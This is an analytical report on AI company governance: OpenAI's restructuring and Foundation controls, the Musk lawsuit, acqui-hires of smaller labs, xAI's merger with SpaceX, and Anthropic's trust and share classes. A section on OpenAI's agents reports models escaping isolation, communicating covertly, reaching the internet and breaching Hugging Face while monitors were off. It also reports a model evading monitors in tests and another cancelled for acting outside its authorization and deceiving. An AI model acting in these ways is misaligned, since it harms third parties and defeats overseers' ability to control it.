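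| Major changes | The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, or create new shares that vote on directors | Most Foundation directors also sit on the company's board |
| Priority of the mission | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns | OpenAI has not published a full definition of "safety and security" |
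| Safety committee | It belongs to the Foundation and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk limits | The contract that gives it a right of approval is secret |
| Separate directors | The committee's chair, and within a year at least one other director, sit only on the Foundation's board | The other directors can sit on both |
| Information and help | The chair can attend the company's board meetings, and the company supplies staff and technology to the Foundation free | The Foundation has to ask for the help |
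| Charter | The company publishes OpenAI's Charter as its guiding principles, including the promise to help a competitor | The promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation |
| State oversight | OpenAI meets state officials regularly and gives 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control or mission | Notice alone does not block the change |

OpenAI also promised yearly public reports on its progress towards the mission, a majority of independent directors on the company's board, and yearly training for anyone who sits on both boards about their separate duties. It agreed to leave both headquarters in California and to keep reducing risks to teenagers. The memorandum ends only if both sides consent in writing.

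The Class N shares are separate from the Foundation's 26% stake. Orson Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the Foundation could sell the whole stake and still control the board. But the stake helps protect the directors it has appointed, because other shareholders can remove a director with two-thirds of the votes. If every ordinary share carries one vote and the Foundation votes against removal, the others need

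66.7 / 74 = 90%

of the remaining shares. If the Foundation sold its stake, they would need only two-thirds. Shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, and the Foundation would choose the replacements.

Giving the mission priority goes further than the balancing the law ordinarily requires of a PBC's directors. How far that priority extends depends on which decisions count as safety decisions. Under the memorandum, these include everything the safety committee does, but other cases could be disputed, such as whether to rush a test to meet a launch date. Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's directors disagreed over a similar boundary. OpenAI's Foundation is in a stronger position than those directors were, because it can replace the company's board if they disagree.

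The *Report Card* also criticizes OpenAI for dropping "safety" from its mission statement during the restructuring. The states tied the company to the mission as stated in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which the recapitalization did not change. The new wording therefore probably matters more as a sign of the company's attitude than as a legal change.

### Microsoft keeps its licence after AGI

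Microsoft's original licence excluded AGI, so OpenAI's nonprofit board could have withheld AGI from Microsoft, its largest funder, or kept it off the market. Under the agreement of October 2025, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products last until 2032 and include models built after AGI. If OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI, an independent panel of experts must verify the claim.

Under that agreement, Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue would still end once the panel confirmed a declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would also end then, or in 2030 if that came first. OpenAI could now buy computing power without first offering the business to Microsoft.

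Not For Private Gain called the end of nonprofit control over AGI "a poignant loss". But the old clause gave OpenAI's board a serious conflict of interest, because OpenAI stood to gain commercially by declaring AGI early and cutting Microsoft off. The expert panel reduces that conflict. The board would also have had trouble using the clause against a company that supplied most of OpenAI's computers. Even so, the Foundation lost a formal right to withhold AGI from sale for reasons unrelated to safety, such as ensuring that the benefits reached everyone.

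### Musk sues too late

Musk's lawsuit could have undone the recapitalization. He argued that his donations, which AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts at $38 million, had created a charitable trust that required OpenAI to use the money for an agreed charitable purpose. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaking that trust and enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. He wanted $150 billion paid to the charity, the for-profit structure dismantled and Altman removed from the board. OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk had sued because he failed to get control of it.

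On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took two hours to decide that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk had filed the case in August 2024, so he was too late if he knew, or should have known, about the alleged breach before August 2021. By then OpenAI had operated a for-profit company for more than two years.

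The jury rejected Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI because he had filed it too late. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, notes that the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure. The verdict therefore left open whether OpenAI had made a charitable promise and, if so, whether it had broken it. According to Piedmont Exedra, the jurors had heard a former safety employee, a former director and an expert on nonprofit governance each suggest that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission.

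Musk wrote on social media that he planned to appeal, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported. The judge thought an appeal would be difficult, because when Musk learned of the alleged breach is a question of fact and "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding. Appeal courts seldom overturn findings of that kind.

### Who else can enforce the mission

American law gives few people the right to sue over a charity's purpose. Donors usually lose any say over a gift once they have made it, unless they attached conditions, so Musk had to prove that his donations created a trust. In many states a charity's own directors can sue on its behalf. The state attorney general is mainly responsible for enforcement, and in Delaware represents the charity's beneficiaries. Jennings's office has noted that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity".

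Only OpenAI and Bonta's office are parties to the California memorandum, and a court in San Francisco would settle their disputes. A researcher or member of the public who thinks OpenAI has broken a condition can complain to the state but probably cannot enforce the memorandum in court. Enforcement therefore depends on elected officials, who have many other cases but can investigate. By July 2026 Bonta's office had confirmed to EyesOnOpenAI that it was investigating OpenAI.

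### The safety committee's record

OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Altman was a member until that September, when OpenAI made it independent of management. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for judging severe risks, a group of staff assesses each model and Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release it (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). The committee can then intervene.

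Kolter testified that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models" and had delayed others by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back. The committee is not publicly known to have caused any release to be cancelled.

Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the testimony and calls it encouraging, but requests details of when and why the committee acted. Without those details, the lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI's executives accept the committee's authority, or that the committee asked only for delays that caused them little trouble. It is also unclear whether either request came after the recapitalization, when investors had more to lose.

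At least one important restriction on a release came from outside OpenAI. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns and to let the government approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026).

### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

The hardest test of the new arrangement began in May 2026, when OpenAI models in training found a way to reach the internet without permission. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, also began to communicate on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. One of OpenAI's teams noticed but did not understand the significance.

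On 27 June OpenAI's security staff linked suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking abilities, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it, unintentionally erasing the message board, and resumed the tests three days later. The agents found another way to communicate and got back onto the internet.

They then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Over a weekend they carried out more than 17,000 actions, stole internal passwords and other credentials, and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realise its models were responsible, and only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to the police. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role on 21 July.

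OpenAI later admitted that the software it uses to monitor models' written reasoning had not been running on these tests. In a letter to Altman, 20 Democratic members of Congress wrote that two employees had told executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to be quick to keep the launches on schedule. The lawmakers took this account from the New York Times, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

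If the account is accurate, the executives gave a commercial reason for a safety decision, which is what the states had tried to prevent. But the condition applies to the company's directors, not to every manager who schedules a test. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with it, which seems about right. Showing a breach would require evidence of what the directors knew and decided.

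The incident also exposed a weakness in relying on a power to stop releases, because the agents did the damage during testing, before anyone had asked the committee to approve a release. The committee's authority also covers safety practices during development, so it could have required better monitoring. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company told the committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI afterwards gave the committee oversight of the investigation, and in September Bonta's office announced an inquiry into the incident.

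Models from Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI's, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. OpenAI has since improved its monitoring. In October it reported that, in a replay of the Hugging Face attack, its new monitors flagged the activity more than 30 hours before the break-in.

### OpenAI delays one model and cancels another

After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer. It was also preparing a model called Astra, which it came to believe could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. This made Astra the company's first model with "Critical" hacking abilities under the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted the pause with Anthropic's insistence that its own precautions were good enough to continue,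 when both companies were expected to go public.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and restricted access to its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack, in which the previous model tried to break into forbidden systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was better at evading the monitors when testers told it to try. Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

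The Preparedness Framework did not yet describe the safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached that level, but Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI was still working them out while preparing Astra for release. The campaign also criticised a second, weaker policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, it does not require OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level. A company has an understandable reason to promise less where it can face legal penalties, but as a result OpenAI can change its strictest commitments most easily.

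On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). It was also more prone to deception than earlier models. The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

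In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) gave OpenAI credit for cancelling GPT-6.1 but thought it "incredibly worrying" that a private company was making the decision at all. The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up revenue for safety. It is weaker evidence about the committee, because OpenAI's two posts on GPT-6 Astra do not mention the committee and Jackson treats the cancellation as the company's own decision. OpenAI's managers also had commercial reasons for caution by then, since another attack could have brought lawsuits, new regulation or trouble with the listing.

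### Safety researchers lose their jobs

A committee of part-time directors depends on employees to report problems. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an outside safety group. OpenAI said it dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. The researchers said they had never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

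Companies have good reason to protect details of their models, because thieves or competitors might use them. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the messages contained. But employees who see colleagues lose their jobs over contact with a safety group may become more reluctant to speak, even to the committee. The members of Congress asked Altman to promise not to dismiss staff for sharing safety information. They also wanted OpenAI to keep a new pause on its most capable models until there was independent oversight.

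### Two boards with mostly the same directors

The Foundation has 11 directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board, so those nine are judging themselves when they consider removing the company's directors. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, thinks the conditions are better than OpenAI's original plan, but told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

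In July 2026 OpenAI appointed the bank executives David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Both run companies that are substantial OpenAI customers. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a software company that is an OpenAI partner. The *Report Card* found that two other directors, Altman and Adam D'Angelo, owned shares in Cerebras, which won a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. The company's board itself decides whether such interests compromise a director's independence.

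Sharing directors is useful because people who attend the company's meetings learn more about its work than outsiders would. Kolter's right to observe those meetings is meant to give the committee the same information without making him responsible for profits.

On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, Paul Christiano joined Kolter as the second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. He led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, then founded a nonprofit research centre and advised the US government on testing advanced models. He joined the safety committee and can attend the company's board meetings but not vote. The OpenAI Foundation welcomed him as "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate". The *Report Card* called the appointment the bare minimum and suspected it was a public relations move after the Hugging Face attack.

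Both descriptions could be true. Christiano can recognise a poor safety test and knows how OpenAI works, which makes him harder to mislead than most outside directors. But he and Kolter have only two of the Foundation's 11 votes, and the committee's power depends on the board, which could change the committee's membership. As of September, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company. Taylor testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". Under the memorandum, though, the Foundation can demand staff and technology from the company, and if the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's judgment prevails.

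### Preparing to list

OpenAI has filed initial paperwork for a stock market listing, which could come as soon as 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Investors would be buying shares in a company whose directors must ignore shareholders' returns in decisions about safety. If a safety delay lowered the share price, shareholders would have a stronger reason to dispute what counts as a safety decision, or to gather the two-thirds vote they need to remove a director.

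The Foundation's approval rights should make it difficult to weaken the Class N shares during a listing without its consent, and Bonta's office would get 21 days' notice. The safety committee's right of approval is less certain because it depends on the unpublished contract between the Foundation and the company. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish the relevant wording and confirm that the right will remain in force after the listing. Aguilar and Bracy want the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI fully discloses these risks. A prospectus could make some of this public, since investors would need to know who can stop the company from selling its main product.

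## Smaller AI labs and corporate research groups taken over since 2023

In November 2023 Microsoft promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI, but Altman's return made the offer unnecessary. Four months later Microsoft hired almost everyone at Inflection AI without buying the company. Amazon and Google soon made similar deals. Meta tightened its control of FAIR, a laboratory it had always owned. Musk merged his AI company, xAI, with his rocket company.

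### Hiring the staff and leaving the company

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022, after Suleyman left Google. Its goal was "creating a personal AI for everyone", and in May 2023 it released Pi, a free chatbot meant to be emotionally intelligent as well as accurate. Microsoft had invested in Inflection and given it a line of credit. The two companies' March 2024 deal had five parts, according to *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority.

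| Part of the deal | What it did |
|---|---|
| Job offers | Almost all the staff moved to Microsoft, where Suleyman became chief executive of its AI division and Simonyan the division's chief scientist |
| Licence | Microsoft could use Inflection's intellectual property, which Inflection still owned and could license to others |
| Waiver | Inflection and its shareholders accepted a payment and gave up any legal claims over the hiring |
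| Credit | Microsoft offered Inflection a larger loan and removed restrictions on how it could spend the money |
| Transition services | Some of the people who had left helped the new staff run Inflection for a while |

TechRepublic's *UK Regulator Deems Microsoft and Inflection AI’s Partnership a Merger* puts the price of the deal at $650 million. Microsoft told the CMA that it did not need the whole company because it already had its own chatbot, Copilot. In Hart's example, a power plant gains little by buying a mine if the mine's manager is indispensable. Microsoft hired Inflection's leaders without buying the company.

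Investors would normally have been the most likely to object, but the waiver settled their claims. Inflection's board kept its formal authority over a company that had lost nearly everyone who could build its models. Because Inflection was a public benefit corporation, its directors had a duty to a public purpose, but that duty did not carry over to Microsoft, an ordinary company. Both companies had agreed with the White House in 2023 to have outsiders test their models before release, so that commitment still applied after the staff moved.

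Inflection named a new chief executive, Sean White, on the day Microsoft announced the hiring, and turned to selling AI to other businesses. The people who had wanted to make a personal AI for everyone went to work on Copilot. In August 2024 Inflection limited how many messages free users could send Pi, to save computing power. Pi might have shrunk even if they had stayed, since Inflection had struggled to attract and keep users.

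Adept, a startup building AI agents for office work, made a similar deal in June 2024. Amazon hired Adept's chief executive, David Luan, along with other founders and staff, and licensed the company's technology. Adept said that training its own models would have required spending much of its time raising money. In August, Google hired Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, the founders of the chatbot company Character.AI, and part of their research team. Google paid more than $2 billion, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*. Character.AI's top lawyer became interim chief executive, and the company began to rely more on models built elsewhere.

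All three remaining companies kept their names and customers but largely stopped competing to train the most advanced models, so any promises they had made about how to train or test such models now applied to little of their work.

### What the regulators decided

The CMA classified the deal as a merger, rejecting Microsoft's argument that it had not acquired a business. Microsoft said that each employee had chosen individually to resign and accept an offer, that no minimum number had to accept, and that Inflection still controlled its products. The CMA reasoned that AI products go out of date quickly without the people who develop them, so the team is the core of the business. In its view, Microsoft had obtained a group with shared projects and ways of working, which it could not have assembled by hiring the same number of people separately. The CMA added that acquiring a team could be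 enough for a merger even without a licence.

The CMA cleared the merger in September 2024 because the chatbot Pi had a very small share of British chatbot use and competitors could easily copy its features. When calculating shares, the CMA counted ChatGPT among Microsoft's products, reasoning that Microsoft's 2019 investment let it influence OpenAI's policy even without a vote on the board.

The European Commission also thought the Inflection deal was a merger, but could not review it after the countries that had asked it to do so withdrew their requests. Germany's competition office agreed that it was a merger, but found that Inflection did too little business in Germany for the office to intervene. American officials reportedly made inquiries about all three deals, but are not known to have blocked or reversed any of them.

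The British decision makes it harder for a buyer to avoid review by leaving an almost empty company behind. It does much less to protect a laboratory's promises, because under competition law regulators consider whether customers will lose a useful alternative. The CMA let the deal stand because Inflection was weak in the market, and a laboratory that gives up sales to keep a safety commitment could look weak in the same way.

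### Meta redirects its own laboratory

Meta, then called Facebook, set up FAIR in 2013 under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, who remained a professor at New York University. FAIR's researchers could publish their findings and release their code, which helped Meta recruit academics who disliked corporate secrecy. This freedom was a management policy that Meta could change on its own, whereas DeepMind's founders had negotiated written promises when they sold their company.

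After its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers, Meta tightened its control over its research lab, FAIR, in 2025 by appointing Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer and introducing a review of research publications. In October it cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, including some at FAIR, but spared the newly recruited team building its most advanced models.

LeCun had clashed with Meta's leaders over the direction of research, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*. He doubted that language models would lead to human-level intelligence and wanted to build systems that understand the physical world. When he left to do this at his own company, Meta said it planned to become a partner. The partnership could let Meta benefit from his research without giving him a say over its main models. The conglomerates Seru studied also turned to alliances with outside researchers.

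Meta had a reasonable case for taking more control of FAIR's work. It was spending billions of dollars on AI and falling behind its competitors, and Aghion and his colleagues' model favours giving a firm control as research gets closer to a product. FAIR's freedom to publish was also not a safety commitment, and some safety researchers think companies should release powerful models less openly than Meta did. But outsiders learn about the flaws in a company's models partly from what its scientists publish, and a company that reviews research for commercial reasons could hold back embarrassing results as easily as valuable ones.

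Despite closer control, several researchers Meta had paid heavily to recruit soon left, some for OpenAI, as Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported.

### Musk merges xAI with SpaceX

Musk started xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a public benefit corporation. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* quotes its purpose, a "material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada law required a yearly assessment and a public report on the company's performance.

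xAI gave up this status in May 2024, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its public mission. xAI also raised $6 billion that month, though there is no public evidence that the investors asked for the change. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him in April 2026, Musk testified that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and agreed that xAI had the same problem, as Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reported. He also confirmed that xAI had not released its most current models as open source, according to Piedmont Exedra.

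In March 2025 xAI bought X, Musk's social network, and on 2 February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI. Musk controlled all three companies, so he was on both sides of each deal. According to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026), xAI had billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, much of which came from Musk's other businesses. SpaceX could support xAI, but the combined company lost $4.27 billion in the first three months of 2026, almost as much as in the whole of 2025.

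Musk held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before its stock market listing, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Each of his Class B shares carries ten votes, and SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that holders of those shares elect a majority of the directors on their own. He can therefore keep control of the board even if other investors own most of the company. OpenAI's Foundation also controls a board through special shares, but its directors owe a duty to a charitable purpose when they vote, and Musk does not.

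Fortune's *Half of xAI's founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) reported that half of the founders had left by February 2026, for reasons that were often unclear. Musk reorganised the remaining staff around four product areas and told them, "What matters is velocity and acceleration" (quoted in Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026)). According to The Decoder, one former employee told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk saw safety measures as censorship. The source was anonymous, but xAI's chatbot, Grok, had generated sexualised images of children. It did so before xAI's merger with SpaceX, so SpaceX's ownership was not the cause.

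The merger probably had more effect on who could use xAI's computers. In May 2026 SpaceX had a contract to rent computing power to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. By November Anthropic was paying about $3.1 billion a month, as Kitson (2026), in *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate*, relayed from the New York Times. At that rate the contract would bring in

$3.1 billion × 12 = $37.2 billion a year

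or about twice SpaceX's entire revenue in 2025. Renting computers to Anthropic and Google now supplies more than half of SpaceX's income, and Musk has warned engineers that he may fire them for "wasting GPUs", or graphics processors, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*. In the same month the company laid off about 60 people who worked on Grok's image and video generator, The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reported.

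Every hour that xAI's researchers use a processor now costs SpaceX rent, whether they are running safety tests or developing new products. No outside investor forced Musk to accept this. He founded xAI, controlled it throughout, and had warned about the dangers of AI for years, yet the company did not keep even the modest legal duty he had chosen for it at the start.

### Researchers can leave, but their promises stay behind

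Noam Shazeer has profited more than almost anyone from being able to leave an employer. While working at Google, he helped invent the transformer, the design behind modern language models. He left in 2021, frustrated that Google would not release a chatbot he had helped build, and co-founded Character.AI. Google then paid more than $2 billion to get him and some of his colleagues back, and he helped lead its Gemini models. In 2026 he left again, for OpenAI.

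His bargaining power did not help keep Google cautious. In 2021 Google was more cautious than he was, and it lost a leading researcher partly because it would not release a product. Companies compete for scarce researchers whether those researchers want more safety work, faster releases or more computing power. A laboratory that delays its models may keep some researchers who admire the decision and lose others who want their work used.

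Thinking Machines Lab shows how little a new company can do to keep its founders. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, announced the company in 2025, and four of her co-founders left within about a year and a half. One of them, Barret Zoph, returned to OpenAI and then left again. Another, Lilian Weng, said that being a co-founder was affecting her health and that she wanted a more focused role. Days later, according to Axios, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve their successors. Neither is known to have left over a broken safety commitment, so their departures did not put pressure on Thinking Machines to keep any safety commitment.

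Leaving can protect a commitment when people go together, state their condition clearly and are hard to replace. The physicists who refused to join Los Alamos as Army officers did all this and were hard to replace, and the Army gave way. The Google employees who resigned over the Pentagon contract were easier to replace, and the company could continue without them. Each resignation also leaves fewer people inside who are willing to object.

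Researchers can instead leave and start an organisation around a commitment they want to keep, as Anthropic's founders did after disagreements at OpenAI. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and its chief executive left for Meta the following year. New laboratories also need money immediately, so founders who leave one funder may have to negotiate with another. By late 2025, training one leading model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and Axios expected that large companies might eventually buy the startups that could not keep up.

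This bargaining power may not last. Some researchers told Axios that they expect to be worth less to employers as AI systems take over more of the work of building AI. In Hart's terms, the researchers would no longer be indispensable, and ownership of the computers would matter more.

### EleutherAI refuses $100 million

EleutherAI began as a group of volunteers on Discord. They wanted researchers to be able to study large language models freely, and were angry that OpenAI had not released GPT-3. In early 2022 they published GPT-NeoX-20B, for a time the largest open-source language model in the world. In early 2023 EleutherAI became a nonprofit institute with more than 20 full-time researchers. It explained that many core members had left for jobs or to start companies, and that the rest found it hard to do advanced research after a 40-hour working week.

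A prominent venture capitalist later promised to raise $100 million for the group if it gave up its nonprofit status. Stella Biderman, its executive director, declined, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). The investor is unnamed and the account is hers, so the exact terms are unknown. The group's annual budget was less than $3 million, so the offer was worth at least

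$100 million / $3 million = 33 years of spending

and nearly three-quarters of the $137 million or so that donors gave OpenAI in its first four years, by The Chronicle of Philanthropy's count.

EleutherAI still relies on outside funders and has taken grants from foundations and two AI companies, Hugging Face and Stability AI. None of them is known to control it, and independence is easier to keep when a budget is small and comes from several sources. Foundations still ask Biderman how they can be sure she won't "pull an OpenAI".

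Biderman said EleutherAI had stopped concentrating on the largest open models because others with far bigger budgets were making them. Even the roughly $6 million that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending to train one of its models was twice EleutherAI's annual budget. EleutherAI also gives a more positive reason, that better public access to models let it turn to studying how they work. Both reasons are plausible. Its Evaluation Harness became a standard tool for measuring open models, and it also researches the safety of models that anyone can download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired away some of its staff at three or four times their EleutherAI salaries.

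The $100 million would not have kept EleutherAI among the leading labs for long. By early 2025 OpenAI was spending at least that much to train a single model, so EleutherAI would soon have had to negotiate a second round of investment, without its nonprofit status.

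## Anthropic's trust, founders' share and stock market listing, 2021–2026

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 and founded Anthropic the following year. At OpenAI, Amodei had reportedly seen Microsoft obtain a veto that weakened the safety promise he cared about most. Anthropic's founders wanted to raise money without giving investors that kind of control, and measured by votes, they succeeded. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, buyers paid nearly $120 billion for shares, but seven founders kept a majority of the general shareholder votes. Nine months earlier, however, Anthropic had dropped its best-known safety commitment, a promise to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle.

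### Why the founders added a trust

Donors had paid OpenAI only 13% of what they pledged, so a nonprofit seemed unlikely to raise enough money for large models. Anthropic's founders chose a public benefit corporation, which can sell shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) gives the company's purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit.

Directors of an ordinary Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) can make an expensive safety decision, but the shareholders who elect them can still vote them out. Only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting the public purpose. In 2023, at the end of its third main funding round, Anthropic created a special class of shares, Class T, and gave all of them to a new Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic wanted directors to have the right incentives "at key junctures" when its decisions would affect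 people far beyond the company.

The trust has places for five trustees. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes it as a "purpose trust", which trustees manage to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people. The first five trustees included Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the OpenAI Foundation's board.

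At first the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors. The number would rise to two and then three as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. Under Anthropic's charter, raising more money could therefore bring the trust closer to a board majority, whereas repeated funding rounds usually give investors control of a startup's board.

Anthropic also let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow as the trust gained power. There was a reasonable case for this, because nobody had tried such a trust before and its members might prove incompetent or deadlocked. But it also meant that shareholders could remove a safeguard meant to limit their own power. Fortune (2026) described an academic paper that rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's, yet singled out investors' power to end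 the trust as a key difference between the two.

Outsiders could not tell how hard the trust would be to remove. In October 2026 the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no way in the company's charter for shareholders to override the trust, and concluded that the override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Under the charter, the trust's Class T stock could not be converted into ordinary shares without the trust's consent. On 22 October, four days before Anthropic publicly filed its prospectus, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

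The trust was slow to gain a majority of the board and soon lost it. By 2026 the trust could fill four of the board's seven seats. It filled the fourth that spring with Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees now made up a majority. In May one of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned. The trust had not replaced him by early October, so its appointees held three of the six occupied seats. The charter at that time let the chief executive, Amodei, break a tie.

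### Five kinds of share

The listing created a new arrangement of votes.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
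| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on a few matters | No |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners, and Anthropic's own charitable fund | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

Class F consists of a single share, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock. In a general vote that includes Classes A and F, shareholders elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders can therefore fill those seats even if every other shareholder objects.

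Without the special share they would have had much less power, because they had divided their ownership roughly equally among seven people, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* pointed out. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder had about 240 million Class A shares before the listing. Anthropic's charitable fund had 846.8 million shares, or about 5% of the company, which implies a total of

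846.8 million / 0.05 ≈ 16.9 billion shares

Each of the seven founders thus owned about 1.4% of Anthropic, or about 10% together. The founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F vote, so any four of them, with less than 6% of the company, can decide a general vote. If no majority agrees, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's votes.

The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking existing shareholders to approve the change. Ewens and Malenko found that founders keep control more often when money is plentiful, and few companies have had as many willing investors as Anthropic. Investors bought the shares even though, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), Anthropic had warned them in its filing that its decisions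 might conflict with their financial interests.

Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the filing left Mann out of the group that controls Class F, though the company thought it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder".

### How the trust replaces its members

Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after notifying the board's nominating committee. Trustees serve one-year terms and can be reappointed without limit, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Investors have no vote on who becomes a trustee, but Anthropic's founders helped choose the first ones. Kevin Frazier, a specialist in AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role might either preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trust's independence. He called the whole arrangement "a gamble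 of sorts on the character of those individuals".

Of the first five trustees, only Shah remained by October 2026. The other trustees at that time were Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. One seat was vacant. Earlier, when Anthropic announced the appointment of the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Shah said the trust needed people who understood how AI affects competition between countries.

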